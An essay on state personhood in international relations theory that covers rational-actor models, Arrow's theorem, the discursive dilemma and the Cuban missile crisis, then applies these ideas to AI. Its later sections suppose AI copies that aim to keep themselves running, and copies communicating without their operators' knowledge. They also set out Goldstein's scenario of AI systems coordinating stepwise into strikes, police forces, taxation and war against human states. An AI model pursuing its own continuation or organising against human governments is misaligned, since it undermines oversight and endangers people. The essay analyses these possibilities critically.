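# Are States Persons? The Personified State in International Relations Theory and Its Application to AI

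## What it means to call a state a person

To call a state a person is to attribute to it properties that people associate first with human beings, such as beliefs, interests and choices. Almost everyone who talks about world politics does this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, the Greek historian Thucydides thought the real cause of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BCE) was the growth of Athenian power, which made the Spartans afraid for their security. Retellings tend to shorten this to "Sparta feared Athens", which attributes the Spartans' fear to their state.

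Readers understand that sentence at once, but it is hard to say what makes it true. It may be true because enough Spartans, or the ones who mattered, were afraid. Or it may be true because Sparta as a body reached a judgement about Athens through its own procedures and acted on it. In *Artificial persons and attributed actions*, Fleming (2017) proposes another reading for sentences about actions, such as "North Korea conducted a nuclear test". On this reading, the sentence identifies the party that owns the act and is responsible for it, whoever performed it, much as a client owns what a lawyer signs for her. This works less well for sentences about fear, because a lawyer can hardly be afraid on a client's behalf.

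According to the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, the idea that a corporate body has a personality is medieval, but Western writers did not routinely apply it to states until the eighteenth century. Scholars of nearly every school now personify states, but few have examined the practice. For a long time the only sustained modern treatment Wendt knew of was Arnold Wolfers's 1959 essay "The Actors in International Politics", an early criticism of the picture of states as billiard balls, solid objects that collide and whose insides make no difference. Much more has appeared since Wendt took up the question, and the dispute is still open. *The state, personified* (2026), a panel description for the British International Studies Association's June conference, places the unitary, rational state at the very heart of the discipline and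 calls the idea of states as feeling persons controversial.

### The theories that need an actor

Political realism is a family of theories in which states compete for power or security under anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, and two states may trade peacefully under it for a century. But a state that is attacked has no police to call, so each must see to its own survival. Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau traced the competition largely to human nature, while neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz emphasized anarchy itself.

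Both owe much to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who described life without government as a war of every man against every man. Hobbes wrote little about relations among states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but later theorists applied his account of individuals to states. This works only if a state is enough like one of Hobbes's individuals, a single party that can feel fear, arm itself and strike first.

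In international relations, rationalism is a method of explanation. A rationalist takes an actor's goals as given, whatever they are, and explains its conduct as the best way it could see to reach them. Many political realists use this method to explain wars, and many liberals, who expect more cooperation between states than realists do, use it to explain treaties.

Constructivists ask where states' goals come from, and answer that interests are largely products of shared ideas. In Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), the fundamental question about any group of states is whether they see one another as enemies, rivals or friends. He named the three resulting "cultures of anarchy" after Hobbes, Locke and Kant. Enemies see a neighbour's new warship as a threat, while friends find it reassuring. Constructivists need the personified state at least as much as the rationalists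 whom textbooks often set them against, because only something rather like a person can be an enemy or a friend.

### The rational actor

Wendt lists four properties of a rational actor:

1. a unitary identity that persists over time;
2. beliefs about its environment;
3. transitive desires that move it to act;
4. the ability to choose rationally, which usually means maximising expected utility.

Desires are transitive when an actor that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Without this property there may be no best option at all, since for every choice the actor could make there is another it would rather have. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes an action might have:

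EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

A rational actor takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to fortify a border. Fortifying means a loss of 5 units whether or not an attack comes. An attack would cause a loss of 100 units without the fortifications and 20 with them. If the probability of attack is *p* either way, the expected loss is 100*p* without fortifications and 5 + 20*p* with them. Fortifying is better if *p* exceeds 5/80, or about 6 per cent.

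The probability in this sum is a belief, the costs stand for desires, and the comparison is the choice. Identity is the easiest of the four to overlook. The state that pays for the walls this year has to be the same state that benefits from them in ten years. It also needs a single value of *p*. If the army puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent and the treasury puts it at 2, then under the formula the state should build the walls on the first figure but not on the second, and the formula doesn't determine which figure is the state's. Theorists who speak of a unitary rational actor assume that some person or procedure has already settled this.

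In this model, "Sparta feared Athens" means only that Sparta rated the danger high enough and stood to lose enough if it came. Nobody has to feel anything. In Wendt's account, a rational actor's beliefs and desires are functional states, and the actor need not be alive or conscious. Experimenters have successfully used the model to explain the behaviour of nonhuman animals. It also applies to machines, and it grew out of an analogy with them. Wendt thinks a person in the full sense must also be an organism and have experiences, so a state could meet all four conditions and still fall well short of being a person in the way a human being is.

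### Kinds of person

Wendt distinguishes three kinds of persons. Psychological persons have certain mental attributes, legal persons hold rights and obligations in a community of law, and moral persons are accountable for their actions under a moral code. An individual can be some of these but not others. An infant in a modern society is a legal person but not yet a psychological or moral one. Women have always been psychological persons, but for much of history the law did not treat them as legal persons.

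Someone or something can become a person through internal make-up or through social recognition. A healthy adult human being qualifies in the first way, by having the necessary biological and cognitive structure. Medieval European courts put animals on trial, with juries and punishments, for crimes against God, people or other beasts. The society that tried these animals recognised them as persons, although they could understand nothing of the proceedings. More recently, in 2017, New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, a status that does not depend on whether rivers think. *Ecological Personhood* (Brito Vieira and Fleming, 2025) draws on Hobbes to explain how a natural entity can speak and act through authorised representatives, much as a state does.

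Wendt sees the same split in the two kinds of sovereignty. Internal sovereignty is political control over a territory, and external sovereignty is recognition by other states as a member of their society. When he was writing in 2004, Taiwan had control without recognition, while Somalia was recognized although no government controlled its territory. The parallel with personhood is loose, because controlling a territory is not the same as having beliefs about it, but it shows that either make-up or recognition can exist without the other.

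States easily qualify as legal persons, since it is enough that other governments sign treaties with a state such as France and hold it to them. Wendt tries to show something harder, that states are also psychological persons because of their internal make-up, or, as he puts it, that they are real for themselves as well as for us. Patrick Jackson, one of the scholars he was answering, held that social practices are what make anything a person. Wendt replies with the example of an animal put on trial. If being recognized as a person were enough, the animal would have been a person in every sense, and it plainly was not. This shows that recognition is not sufficient for having a mind, but it leaves open whether recognition is necessary, which is closer to what Jackson needs.

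### Useful fiction or real thing

In Wendt's experience, most scholars of international relations, when asked whether states really are persons, fall back on the "as if" view: states are not persons, but it is useful to model them as though they were. The underlying thought, as Rummel puts it in *The International Actors*, is that states are legal fictions and that "states do not act"; people in positions of authority do. In March 1969, several thousand men fought on an island in the Ussuri River. Calling this a border clash between the Soviet Union and China makes it intelligible, but on Rummel's account the two states only frame what people do and give it meaning. Even Robert Gilpin, a political realist whose theories refer to states throughout, concluded that "the state does not really exist".

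The view has strong intuitive appeal. Most educated people accept some form of physicalism, the doctrine that reality ultimately consists of physical stuff, and nobody can point to a physical object that is the state over and above its people, buildings and papers. If any thinking occurs, it seems to occur in the heads of officials.

The opposing view is scientific realism, which holds that the unobservable things named by successful theories exist. (It is unrelated to political realism; Gilpin was a political realist but rejected scientific realism about states.) Scientific realists about atoms argue that it would be a miracle if atomic theory worked as well as it does and there were no atoms. Wendt makes the same argument about states. He argues that personifying them helps people make sense of world politics, and that if the idea were only a fiction, we would expect scholars to have replaced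 it with something more exact by now, which they have not done.

The argument is only as strong as the predictive success it starts from, and international relations predicts far less successfully than atomic physics. Models can also succeed while being false about what exists. Engineers correctly calculate the flow of water by treating it as a continuous substance, although it consists of molecules. But physicists can explain in terms of molecules why the continuous model works, and a defender of the "as if" view needs to explain in terms of individual people why the state model works. If every true statement about what a state intends can be translated into statements about what its members intend, the state person is a convenience that scholars could drop without losing knowledge; otherwise, dropping it would lose knowledge. Wendt argues that some of these statements cannot be translated,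 and that states are therefore real agents.

Someone who only wants to forecast whether walls will go up along a border may not care which view is right, since both give the same forecast. The question matters more when the model is applied to a new kind of case, because whether we should expect it to work there depends on why it works for states. It also matters for ethics. Liberals generally hold that individuals are the ultimate bearers of rights and responsibilities, and the "as if" view gives them a quick argument for this, since it implies that there is nobody else to bear them. If states are real agents, that argument fails, and liberals need some other answer to people who demand sacrifices for the state's own sake. Wendt, who wants to keep the liberal principle, names fascism, genocide and war among the potential consequences of such demands.

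### AI actors and AI-run states

In 2024 the international relations theorist Toni Erskine remarked that AI comes closer to the purely rational actor of much international theory than do the states and human beings that the model was meant to represent. The comparison has some merit, because the rational-actor model has roots in work on machines and does not require an actor to have a body or feelings. But Erskine made the remark in passing, in an argument about moral responsibility, and did not base it on tests of how AI systems choose. An AI that chooses well may also lack the other three properties. A developer can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, each with different instructions, and it is unclear whether these are one actor, thousands or none.

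The comparison also conflates AI actors with AI-run states. An AI actor is an AI system, or a coordinated set of them, that pursues its own goals and reasons about what others will do. An AI-run state is one in which AI systems make the main decisions of government, whoever formally holds office. By that definition, a president who signs whatever the system recommends presides over an AI-run state, while one who reads its forecasts but often decides against them does not. Some cases will fall in between, and some of the most consequential would concern the use of force, the subject of Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, "war"* (2026).

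An AI actor would begin with no territory, no citizens and no seat at the United Nations. Whether it counts as an actor depends on its internal make-up, particularly on whether it has one lasting set of beliefs and goals. An AI-run state would keep its population and everything that recognition gives a state, including its treaties and debts, but AI would form its beliefs and make its choices. *Moral Agents, 'Living Machines', but Not People* (2026), a paper for the same British conference, distinguishes "institutional" from "synthetic" agents for related reasons. An AI-run state would be an institution with synthetic parts.

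An answer for one case can therefore be wrong for the other. Each ministry of an AI-run state might use a perfectly consistent AI system, and the state could still be divided because the systems had different goals or different estimates of the danger, like the army and the treasury with their two values of *p*. The two cases can also differ on survival. An AI system that was indifferent to its own replacement could defend the state it governed to the last if that was its task, and an AI actor that cared about staying in operation might have no state to defend.

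## When a government of many people can be modelled as one decision-maker

Anthony de Jasay's *The State* (1985), discussed in Liberty Matters' *How Should the State be Modeled?* (2015), models the state as if it had one will and a single hierarchy of ends. International relations theorists usually do the same. Whether this is justified depends on how the people inside a government combine their preferences and beliefs, and some ordinary ways of combining them do not produce a single hierarchy of ends.

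### Three ministries and a cycle

Suppose a government must choose between war, sanctions and talks with a hostile neighbour, and its three ministries rank the options like this:

| Ministry | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | War | Sanctions | Talks |
| Foreign affairs | Sanctions | Talks | War |
| Finance | Talks | War | Sanctions |

The finance ministry's ranking is rational, though it may look odd. Talks cost little, and the ministry would rather pay for a short war than lose trade to sanctions for a decade.

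If the ministries vote on the options two at a time, war beats sanctions with the votes of defence and finance, and sanctions beat talks with the votes of defence and foreign affairs. But talks beat war with the votes of foreign affairs and finance. The government's preferences are therefore not transitive, even though each ministry's are. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

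The government will still reach a decision, which will depend on the order of the votes. If it votes first between war and sanctions, and then between the winner and talks, it chooses talks. Starting with sanctions against talks leads to war, and starting with talks against war leads to sanctions. An official who controls the order can get any of the three outcomes without changing anyone's mind. A foreign analyst who saw the government choose war might infer that it preferred war to talks, even though most of its ministries preferred talks to war.

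According to a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2013), formal models of utility maximisation have to assume only that there are no such cycles, so this government fails to meet their one requirement.

Majority voting is one procedure among many, and a government might hope to find a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two options, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet five conditions at once:

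1. It works whatever coherent rankings the members happen to have.
2. It always produces a collective ranking, possibly with ties but never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No single member's preferences always prevail.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two.

Some readers have taken Arrow's theorem to mean that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, while others reply that a decent procedure need not meet all five of the theorem's conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The theorem is less of a problem for modelling a state than it sounds, because it rules out a procedure guaranteed to work for every combination of rankings, and a modeller may need only one that works for the combinations that actually arise. Of the 216 ways three ministries can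 rank three options without ties, only 12 produce a majority cycle, although the proportion grows as options are added.

Cycles also disappear when everyone places the options on the same scale and likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Suppose the three ministries judge talks, sanctions and war this way, on a scale from mild to harsh. The finance ministry would then rank talks first, sanctions second and war last. Sanctions would beat both alternatives, whatever the order of the votes. The government would behave as if it were one moderate person, even though its ministries disagree.

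A government can also reach a coherent ranking by dropping the fourth condition and letting one person's preferences decide the outcome. An autocracy may therefore fit the unitary model better than a cabinet does, at least if the autocrat's own preferences are coherent.

### When the reasons and the decision come apart

Preferences are only half of what a rational actor needs, and beliefs are harder to combine. Suppose three ministers agree that the government should attack if, and only if, the threat from its neighbour is real and force would work. They judge the matter as follows:

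| Minister | The threat is real | Force would work | Therefore attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign affairs | Yes | No | No |
| Finance | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister's views are consistent, but the government holds, by two votes to one on each question, that the threat is real, that force would work, and that it should not attack. In *Social Choice Theory*, List traces the modern discussion of this problem to a 1986 article on courts by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. The philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general version the discursive dilemma. The votes could also be spread over several meetings, with the cabinet deciding on the threat in March, the military plan in April and the attack in May. An ally that had read the first two decisions would then confidently but wrongly predict an attack.

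List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. When the questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure that accepts every consistent set of individual judgments and treats all members equally and all questions alike can always return a consistent and complete set of collective judgments.

The premise-based procedure gives up the last of these requirements. The ministers vote only on whether the threat is real and whether force would work, and the government derives its decision from the results, which in this case is to attack. Its conduct is now consistent with its beliefs, which is necessary if outsiders are to predict one from the other. The procedure has no built-in tendency towards action. In an example in Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), a court must grant a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible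 evidence or a forced confession. Two of the three judges favour a retrial, each on a different ground, but neither ground has a majority, so there is no retrial if the judges vote on the grounds.

The drawback is that the government can act against the judgement of most of its members. In the example, two of the three ministers think the attack is a mistake. Suppose the attack also requires an ally's consent, and each minister doubts a different one of the three premises. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the government goes to war although every minister believes it should not.

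Ministers may also be tempted to vote dishonestly. The foreign minister, who believes that the threat is real but that force would fail, can prevent the attack by voting that there is no threat. The government's official view is then that its neighbour is harmless, although two of its three ministers do not believe this, and it may cut its defences as a result. Someone must also decide which questions count as premises, and that person gains some of the power held by the official who set the agenda in the earlier example.

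Alternatively, the ministers can vote only on the attack itself. This respects the majority, but it leaves the government with no agreed view of the threat to use in its next decision. Some philosophers treat the gap between what a group concludes and what most of its members conclude as evidence that groups can be agents in their own right. Whether or not they are right, some governments reason from agreed premises, and these are easier to model as one decision-maker than those that do not.

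As with cycles, the problem may not arise if disagreement is orderly. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) proves that majority judgments are consistent when the members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Arranging them from hawks to doves might work. The three ministers above can't be arranged this way, because the defence minister would have to stand at one end and also be next to both colleagues.

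### Conditions for treating a divided state as one actor

The political scientist Christopher Achen asked when a state with bureaucratic politics, in which departments compete over policy, can be represented as a unitary rational actor. One answer relies on a weighted sum, an approach that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi's work in the 1950s. Arrow's procedures use only the order in which members rank the options. If the strength of their preferences counts as well, and there is a common unit for comparing it, then, as List reports, adding up utilities satisfies all of Arrow's other requirements. The state's utility from an outcome *x* is then

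U_state(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + w₃U₃(x)

where each *w* measures how much influence a ministry has.

Suppose the defence ministry assigns war a utility of 10, sanctions 6 and talks 0. Foreign affairs assigns sanctions 10, talks 8 and war 0, and finance assigns talks 10, war 3 and sanctions 0. These are the same rankings that produced the cycle. With equal weights, the totals are 18 for talks, 16 for sanctions and 13 for war, so the state prefers talks to sanctions and sanctions to war. If the defence ministry has double weight, war comes first with 23, ahead of sanctions with 22. Either way, the state's ranking is coherent, because numerical totals cannot form a cycle. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His objection matters less here than in ethics, because the weights describe how much influence each ministry has, and the sum need not measure anyone's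 welfare.

The weights must stay fixed, however. If the defence ministry dominates decisions about war and the finance ministry dominates decisions about trade, the state may behave like one person in war and another in trade. The ministries must also agree about probabilities, unlike the army and the treasury in the previous section, which put the chance of an attack at 20 and 2 per cent. If both care equally about the border walls and have equal weight, the state acts on the average, 11 per cent, and builds. The state might also be able to move its gold, which would cost as much as the walls and save as much in an attack. If only the treasury has a stake in the gold, the state acts on the treasury's estimate and doesn't move it. No single estimate of the chance of an attack would justify both decisions.

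The threshold of about 6 per cent applies to both precautions. The state's decision about its walls implies that it puts the chance of attack above this threshold, but its decision about its gold implies a chance below it. No single value of *p* accounts for both decisions, so the two departments would have to pool their intelligence, as well as combine their preferences in a weighted sum, to become one actor.

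A group that can be modelled as one actor may still have different preferences from its members. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper about firms, treats decision rules as reshaping the group's preferences. A unanimity rule makes the group more averse to risk, because its utility from each outcome is roughly that of its least satisfied member. Under polyarchy, where one member's approval is enough to go ahead, the group seeks risk because its utility is roughly that of its most satisfied member.

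For example, one minister might value each unit of territory gained or lost at 1, and another might value it at 2. Both would be indifferent to the state taking an even bet to win or lose one unit. Under unanimity, the gain counts as 1 and the loss as 2, so the state refuses the bet. Under polyarchy, the gain counts as 2 and the loss as 1, so the state takes it. The only difference is how many ministers must sign an order, but a theorist who learned that one state was cautious and another reckless might attribute this to national character.

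### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered an air strike, an invasion and diplomacy before he settled on a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union eventually withdrew the missiles. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained the blockade in three ways. He expanded the analysis into *Essence of Decision* (1971), which became one of the best-known books on foreign policy.

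Graham Allison's rational actor model treats the United States in the Cuban missile crisis as a single decision-maker comparing the benefits and drawbacks of its options. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, and an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and risked retaliation, perhaps in Berlin. A blockade showed resolve, used American naval strength close to home, and left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, room to retreat.

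The organizational process model focuses instead on the routines of large organisations. The Air Force could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile, partly because its manuals classed the missiles as mobile, and this made a limited strike look less attractive. Soviet crews built the sites without camouflage, much as they would have at home. Some American officials looked for a strategic purpose behind this, but there may not have been one.

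In the governmental politics model, the decision results from bargaining among officials with different interests and degrees of access to the president. The military chiefs pressed for an attack, while Attorney General Robert Kennedy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worked against one. The blockade was the option that drew a strong enough coalition.

These accounts are partly compatible. An organisation's routines can produce the beliefs on which a single decision-maker acts. If the president accepts the Air Force's estimate, it becomes the state's estimate. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison underrated the president, who chooses most of these officials and decides which of them to listen to. If Krasner is right, the state could still choose as a single decision-maker despite the quarrels in the White House, because one man's ranking of the options prevailed. The uncamouflaged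 sites are harder to reconcile with this model, because there a state did something important that nobody at the top seems to have chosen.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticized Allison more thoroughly. They sorted models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share goals, whether decision-makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. Allison's rational actor has complete information, which they considered much too simple, because uncertainty about other states' strength and motives is central to international relations. When this model fails to explain a decision, we can't tell from Allison's comparison whether the state was divided or was perfectly united but did not know enough.

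Bendor and Hammond also found that the two models with many decision-makers overlap. Allison presents one as a theory of routines and the other as a theory of bargaining, but both can be read as describing imperfectly rational officials with conflicting goals and incomplete information. They add that several important propositions in the organizational model are wrong on logical grounds. Allison published a revised edition with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the original's conceptual problems. Allison's work remains useful mostly as a warning that when a state's act looks purposeful, this is weak evidence that anyone had that purpose.

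### Copies of one AI model

Bendor and Hammond's classification includes a case that Allison largely passed over, in which many decision-makers share the same goals. People who treat a thousand copies of an AI model as a single actor probably have something like this case in mind. The copies have the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that govern its response to any input. Given the same input, two copies will respond alike, apart from some randomness in how they generate text.

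Deployed copies of a model seldom have the same input. A company can instruct one copy to sell a house for as much as possible while a buyer instructs another, with identical weights, to pay as little as possible. Whether the copies form one actor depends on where their goals come from. If the goals come mainly from instructions, copies with different instructions are different actors, and three copies advising three ministries could reproduce the cycle over war, sanctions and talks. If training has given the model goals that persist under any instructions, the copies might all rank outcomes the same way, and then no cycle could arise.

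Even then, the goals have to be about the same thing. If each copy of a model aims to keep itself running, the copies become rivals when there is only enough computing power for one. They would not have this conflict if they all aimed to keep the model running somewhere.

Shared goals do not guarantee shared beliefs either. Suppose three copies all want to attack only if the threat is real and force would work, but each has read different intelligence files. They can run into the discursive dilemma just as the three ministers did. Unlike the ministers, a copy can remedy this by passing its entire record to another in seconds. But a model can take in only so much at once, and if every copy reads everything, there is little point in dividing the work. Bendor and Hammond likewise observe that a team of perfectly rational people with a common goal still has to settle who should tell what to whom.

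Practical experience with AI agents supports this. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a research system in which one AI model directed several copies of another, each searching for part of an answer. The team did far better than a single agent on the company's own tests. But when the lead agent gave vague instructions, the copies duplicated one another's searches and left gaps, even though their goals did not conflict. A person had set the goal and the lead agent divided up the work, so the result is evidence about copies under central direction. We can infer little from it about whether copies would organise themselves, or would keep working together if their instructions conflicted.

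Unity also has a drawback, which Condorcet's jury theorem helps explain. If each of three people has an independent 70 per cent chance of judging a question correctly, a majority of them will be right about 78 per cent of the time. With 101 people, the figure is above 99.99 per cent. This gain depends on people making different mistakes. List notes that adding voters does not improve reliability when their votes are perfectly correlated. If 101 copies of an AI model all read radar signals the same way, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is also right only 70 per cent of the time, and their unanimity may give a president false confidence. An AI-run state that staffed every ministry with the same model could be more united than any human cabinet, but it could also have fewer people or systems likely to notice its mistakes.

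### A "country of geniuses"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, compares advanced AI to a country. He asks readers to suppose that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He asks what the national security adviser of a major state should make of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Amodei thinks such AI may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

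Amodei's comparison of AI to a new country of 50 million geniuses conveys scale well and presents the problem to people whose job is to think about foreign powers. It also encourages them to treat the country as a person. An adviser will ask what it wants and how strong it is, and both questions presuppose that 50 million minds add up to one actor. Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses could have "an extremely wide range of motivations", from obedient to alien. This could mean that they would all share the same motives but nobody knows which, in which case there is one actor with unknown goals. It could also mean that their motives would differ from one another, in which case there is a population, and an adviser would want to know who, if anyone, could give it orders.

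The phrase can also be used for AI that is not an actor at all. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel discussed with Amodei why China and America could not both have a country of geniuses in a data centre, the "country" was something a state might own, like a fleet. The word "country" makes it easy to skip checking which of these descriptions is true, but that would be the adviser's first task. The adviser would need to ask whose instructions the copies follow, whether they can communicate without their operators' knowledge, and whether they pursue anything in common when their instructions differ.

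### Collective decisions without a government

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks how AI systems without a government could coordinate well enough to threaten humanity. He considers systems that have roughly human abilities, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He thinks that to fight a state, they would not need a full state of their own, only enough collective decision-making to gather the power to compete with human states.

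He imagines this developing in steps. AI systems might begin with small joint actions, such as strikes against companies that employ them. They might then pool resources for shared benefits, such as research into AI capabilities, and adopt formal rules for combining their preferences. Later they could pay for police forces to protect one another, which might grow strong enough to resist a small state, and finally they could levy taxes backed by force. Online polls, cryptocurrencies and cyberattacks could serve some of the functions that ballots, treasuries and courts serve for humans. Very large AI corporations are another possible route. The outcome also depends on people, who might exclude AI systems from existing governments, admit them with partial rights, or set up a democratic AI government in the hope of making war less likely.

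The sequence is a conjecture, and its middle step is harder than the technology makes it look. An online poll can collect a million preferences in a moment, but majority votes can still produce cycles, and Arrow's theorem applies to groups of AI systems as well as to governments. Copies of an AI system with a common goal would have an advantage at this step over systems from different developers with different goals.

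Goldstein also replies that war does not require an AI government. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems within existing states might fight one, much as an ethnic group might. Poorly coordinated systems could still wage a guerrilla campaign, especially in a state with weak institutions, and if they won they might found an AI state. He therefore intends his analysis to cover a single superintelligent agent, a "swarm of identical, less powerful agents", and a union or government of AI systems that differ from one another. He argues that the structure of these agents matters less than the structure of the game they are playing.

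Goldstein is surely right that a divided group can fight, as human rebels often have, but it is less clear that one analysis fits all these cases. His model of war assumes two parties that each estimate their chances, compare a settlement with fighting, and accept or refuse. A swarm of AIs with no means of reaching a collective decision can blow up a power station, but it cannot accept an offer, so a government could not make a peace agreement with it.

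## Wendt's argument that states are real agents

Wendt argues that a state is an agent in its own right, in addition to the people who make its decisions. A cabinet that votes in the right way can behave like one decision-maker, but this leaves open whether anything besides the ministers makes the decision. In his 1999 book and 2004 article, Wendt holds that states are intentional, meaning that they have purposes and act on them, and that a state's intentions are more than a summary of its members' intentions. He cites the success of theories that personify states as evidence, and argues that a scientific view of the world does not rule out state intentions.

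### The miracle argument

Suganami (2002), in *On Wendt's philosophy*, quotes the central passage of Wendt's 1999 book, which starts from the German invasion of the Soviet Union. Someone who on 21 June 1941 attributed to the German state an intention to invade the next day would have correctly predicted what millions of people did on the 22nd. Wendt thinks this prediction would have been difficult or impossible without that attribution. He argues that it would be a miracle if a concept that predicted behaviour so well referred to nothing, so it probably refers to something real. In his second example, John refuses to pay his taxes on the grounds that the United States is only a fiction, and the consequences will be as real to him as a stubbed toe.

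Suganami objects that Wendt confuses the question of whether the state is real with the question of whether it is an agent with intentions. John's troubles bear on the first question. A sensible person who thought state intentions were a fiction would still pay taxes, because tax officials and courts act on the fiction very effectively. Suganami accepts that states exist, as other institutions do, because people treat them as an important part of their world. He thinks talk of their intentions is a useful fiction, most useful where the state is effective, as Germany was when its army carried out Hitler's decision.

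An observer who knew that Hitler had ordered the attack, and that his army obeyed him, could have predicted the events of 22 June without attributing anything to Germany. A better test would be a case in which reasoning about the state's goals predicts events more accurately than reasoning about its leader.

Long-run patterns are more promising, since they outlast particular leaders. In *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), Peter Lomas doubted that the state is ever in practice the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes. This doubt does not defeat Wendt's argument, because human beings are imperfect agents too. Wendt replied in *How not to argue against state personhood* (2005) that the ability to explain important patterns was at stake. One of his examples is balancing, in which states arm or form alliances against a powerful rival. But scholars disagree about how regularly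 states balance, which makes balancing a weak basis for an argument from miracles.

List gives a more careful version in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that we should provisionally believe in whatever our best explanations require, so if we can't explain an organised group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we should provisionally believe that it is one. This covers firms and states but not the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent doesn't help explain their movements. Cox and Levine use a similar test in international relations, and find agency where events can't be explained without it.

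There is less evidence that rational-actor models of states are indispensable than that they are useful. List points out that political realists apply these models to states, and that scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. This shows that the models are popular and that nobody has found a good replacement, but one may still be possible.

### What successful prediction shows

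Wendt also relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that a system is intentional if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by someone who treats it as having beliefs and goals. Dennett calls treating a system this way the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess computer takes this stance by assuming that the machine wants to win and will notice an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its program.

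Dennett's test fits awkwardly with the miracle argument, which treats successful prediction as evidence of something further, as a trail in a cloud chamber is evidence of a particle. On Dennett's test, being an intentional system is nothing more than being predictable in this way. Effective states would then pass easily, but Wendt and Suganami would have little left to disagree about, since both accept that the predictions work for such states.

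List prefers to treat predictability as evidence of agency. In his view, an agent must have representations of how things are and of how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. We can partly check this by looking inside a government. An intelligence assessment works as one of the state's beliefs if the cabinet adopts it and the ministries plan by it, but not if each ministry files it away and follows its own estimate, even if foreigners happen to predict the government well.

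### Reducing a state's intentions to those of its members

Physicalism seems to rule out group intentions. If minds depend on brains and a state has no brain of its own, its intentions must apparently be those of the people in it. Wendt accepts physicalism for this part of his argument and tries to show that it is compatible with group intentions.

People can act together without forming a group agent. A war requires both armies to fight and ends if one surrenders, but the two armies are not one agent. Members of a group agent see themselves as part of a group with a shared goal. A poetry-reading group may meet this condition without anyone in charge. States and companies also have a central authority that can bind their members. Wendt places the European Union in between because it has institutions but is decentralised, and he thinks it is less capable of acting as an agent.

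The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that shared intentions consist entirely of individual ones. Roughly, two people intend to paint a house together if each intends that they do so, and each knows that the other intends it, knows that the other knows, and so on. Moen (2021) notes in *Eliminating Group Agency* that Bratman does not attribute the intention to a "superagent". If this account were applied to states, "France intends to sign" would be shorthand for the interlocking intentions of many French people.

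Wendt collects five criticisms of this approach:

1. It is circular. It explains the state by the intentions of its citizens, but nobody is a citizen unless there is already a state.
2. Groups can intend things that none of their members intend. People may go along with a policy out of solidarity, under coercion, to avoid conflict, or because a decision rule commits them to it.
3. The same group intention can survive a change in who holds it. Wendt's example is the American invasion of Iraq, and he adds that a state can persist after every one of its members has been replaced.
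4. Groups do things that no individual can do alone, such as waging war or imposing sanctions.
5. People can intend only what they control, and no individual controls what a group does.

Wendt's point about war and sanctions, which he considers arguably decisive, looks like one of the weaker ones. Two people may each be unable to lift a piano alone, yet each can intend that they carry it together. The point about control is also doubtful, because a president who orders an invasion controls it much as someone who hires a builder controls the building of a house. Iraq is a risky example, since a different president might well not have invaded.

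Bratman has a harder time explaining policies that no member favours, such as a war that a cabinet's voting procedure commits it to against every minister's judgement. A reductionist can say that, after the vote, each minister intends to carry out the decision. But the ministers have that intention only because of the procedure, so the explanation has to include the procedure as well as their opinions. Colin Wight, one of the scholars Wendt was answering, took a middle position, arguing that the state can't be reduced to its members but its intentions can.

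### Supervenience

Physicalists use supervenience to say that one thing depends on another without being reducible to it. A face on a screen supervenes on the pixels because it can't change unless some pixels do, although many arrangements of pixels can show the same face. Wendt applies this to states, arguing that if the members of two states had identical intentions, the states would too. But two states can have identical intentions even if their members' intentions differ, so a state's intentions depend on its members without depending on any particular members.

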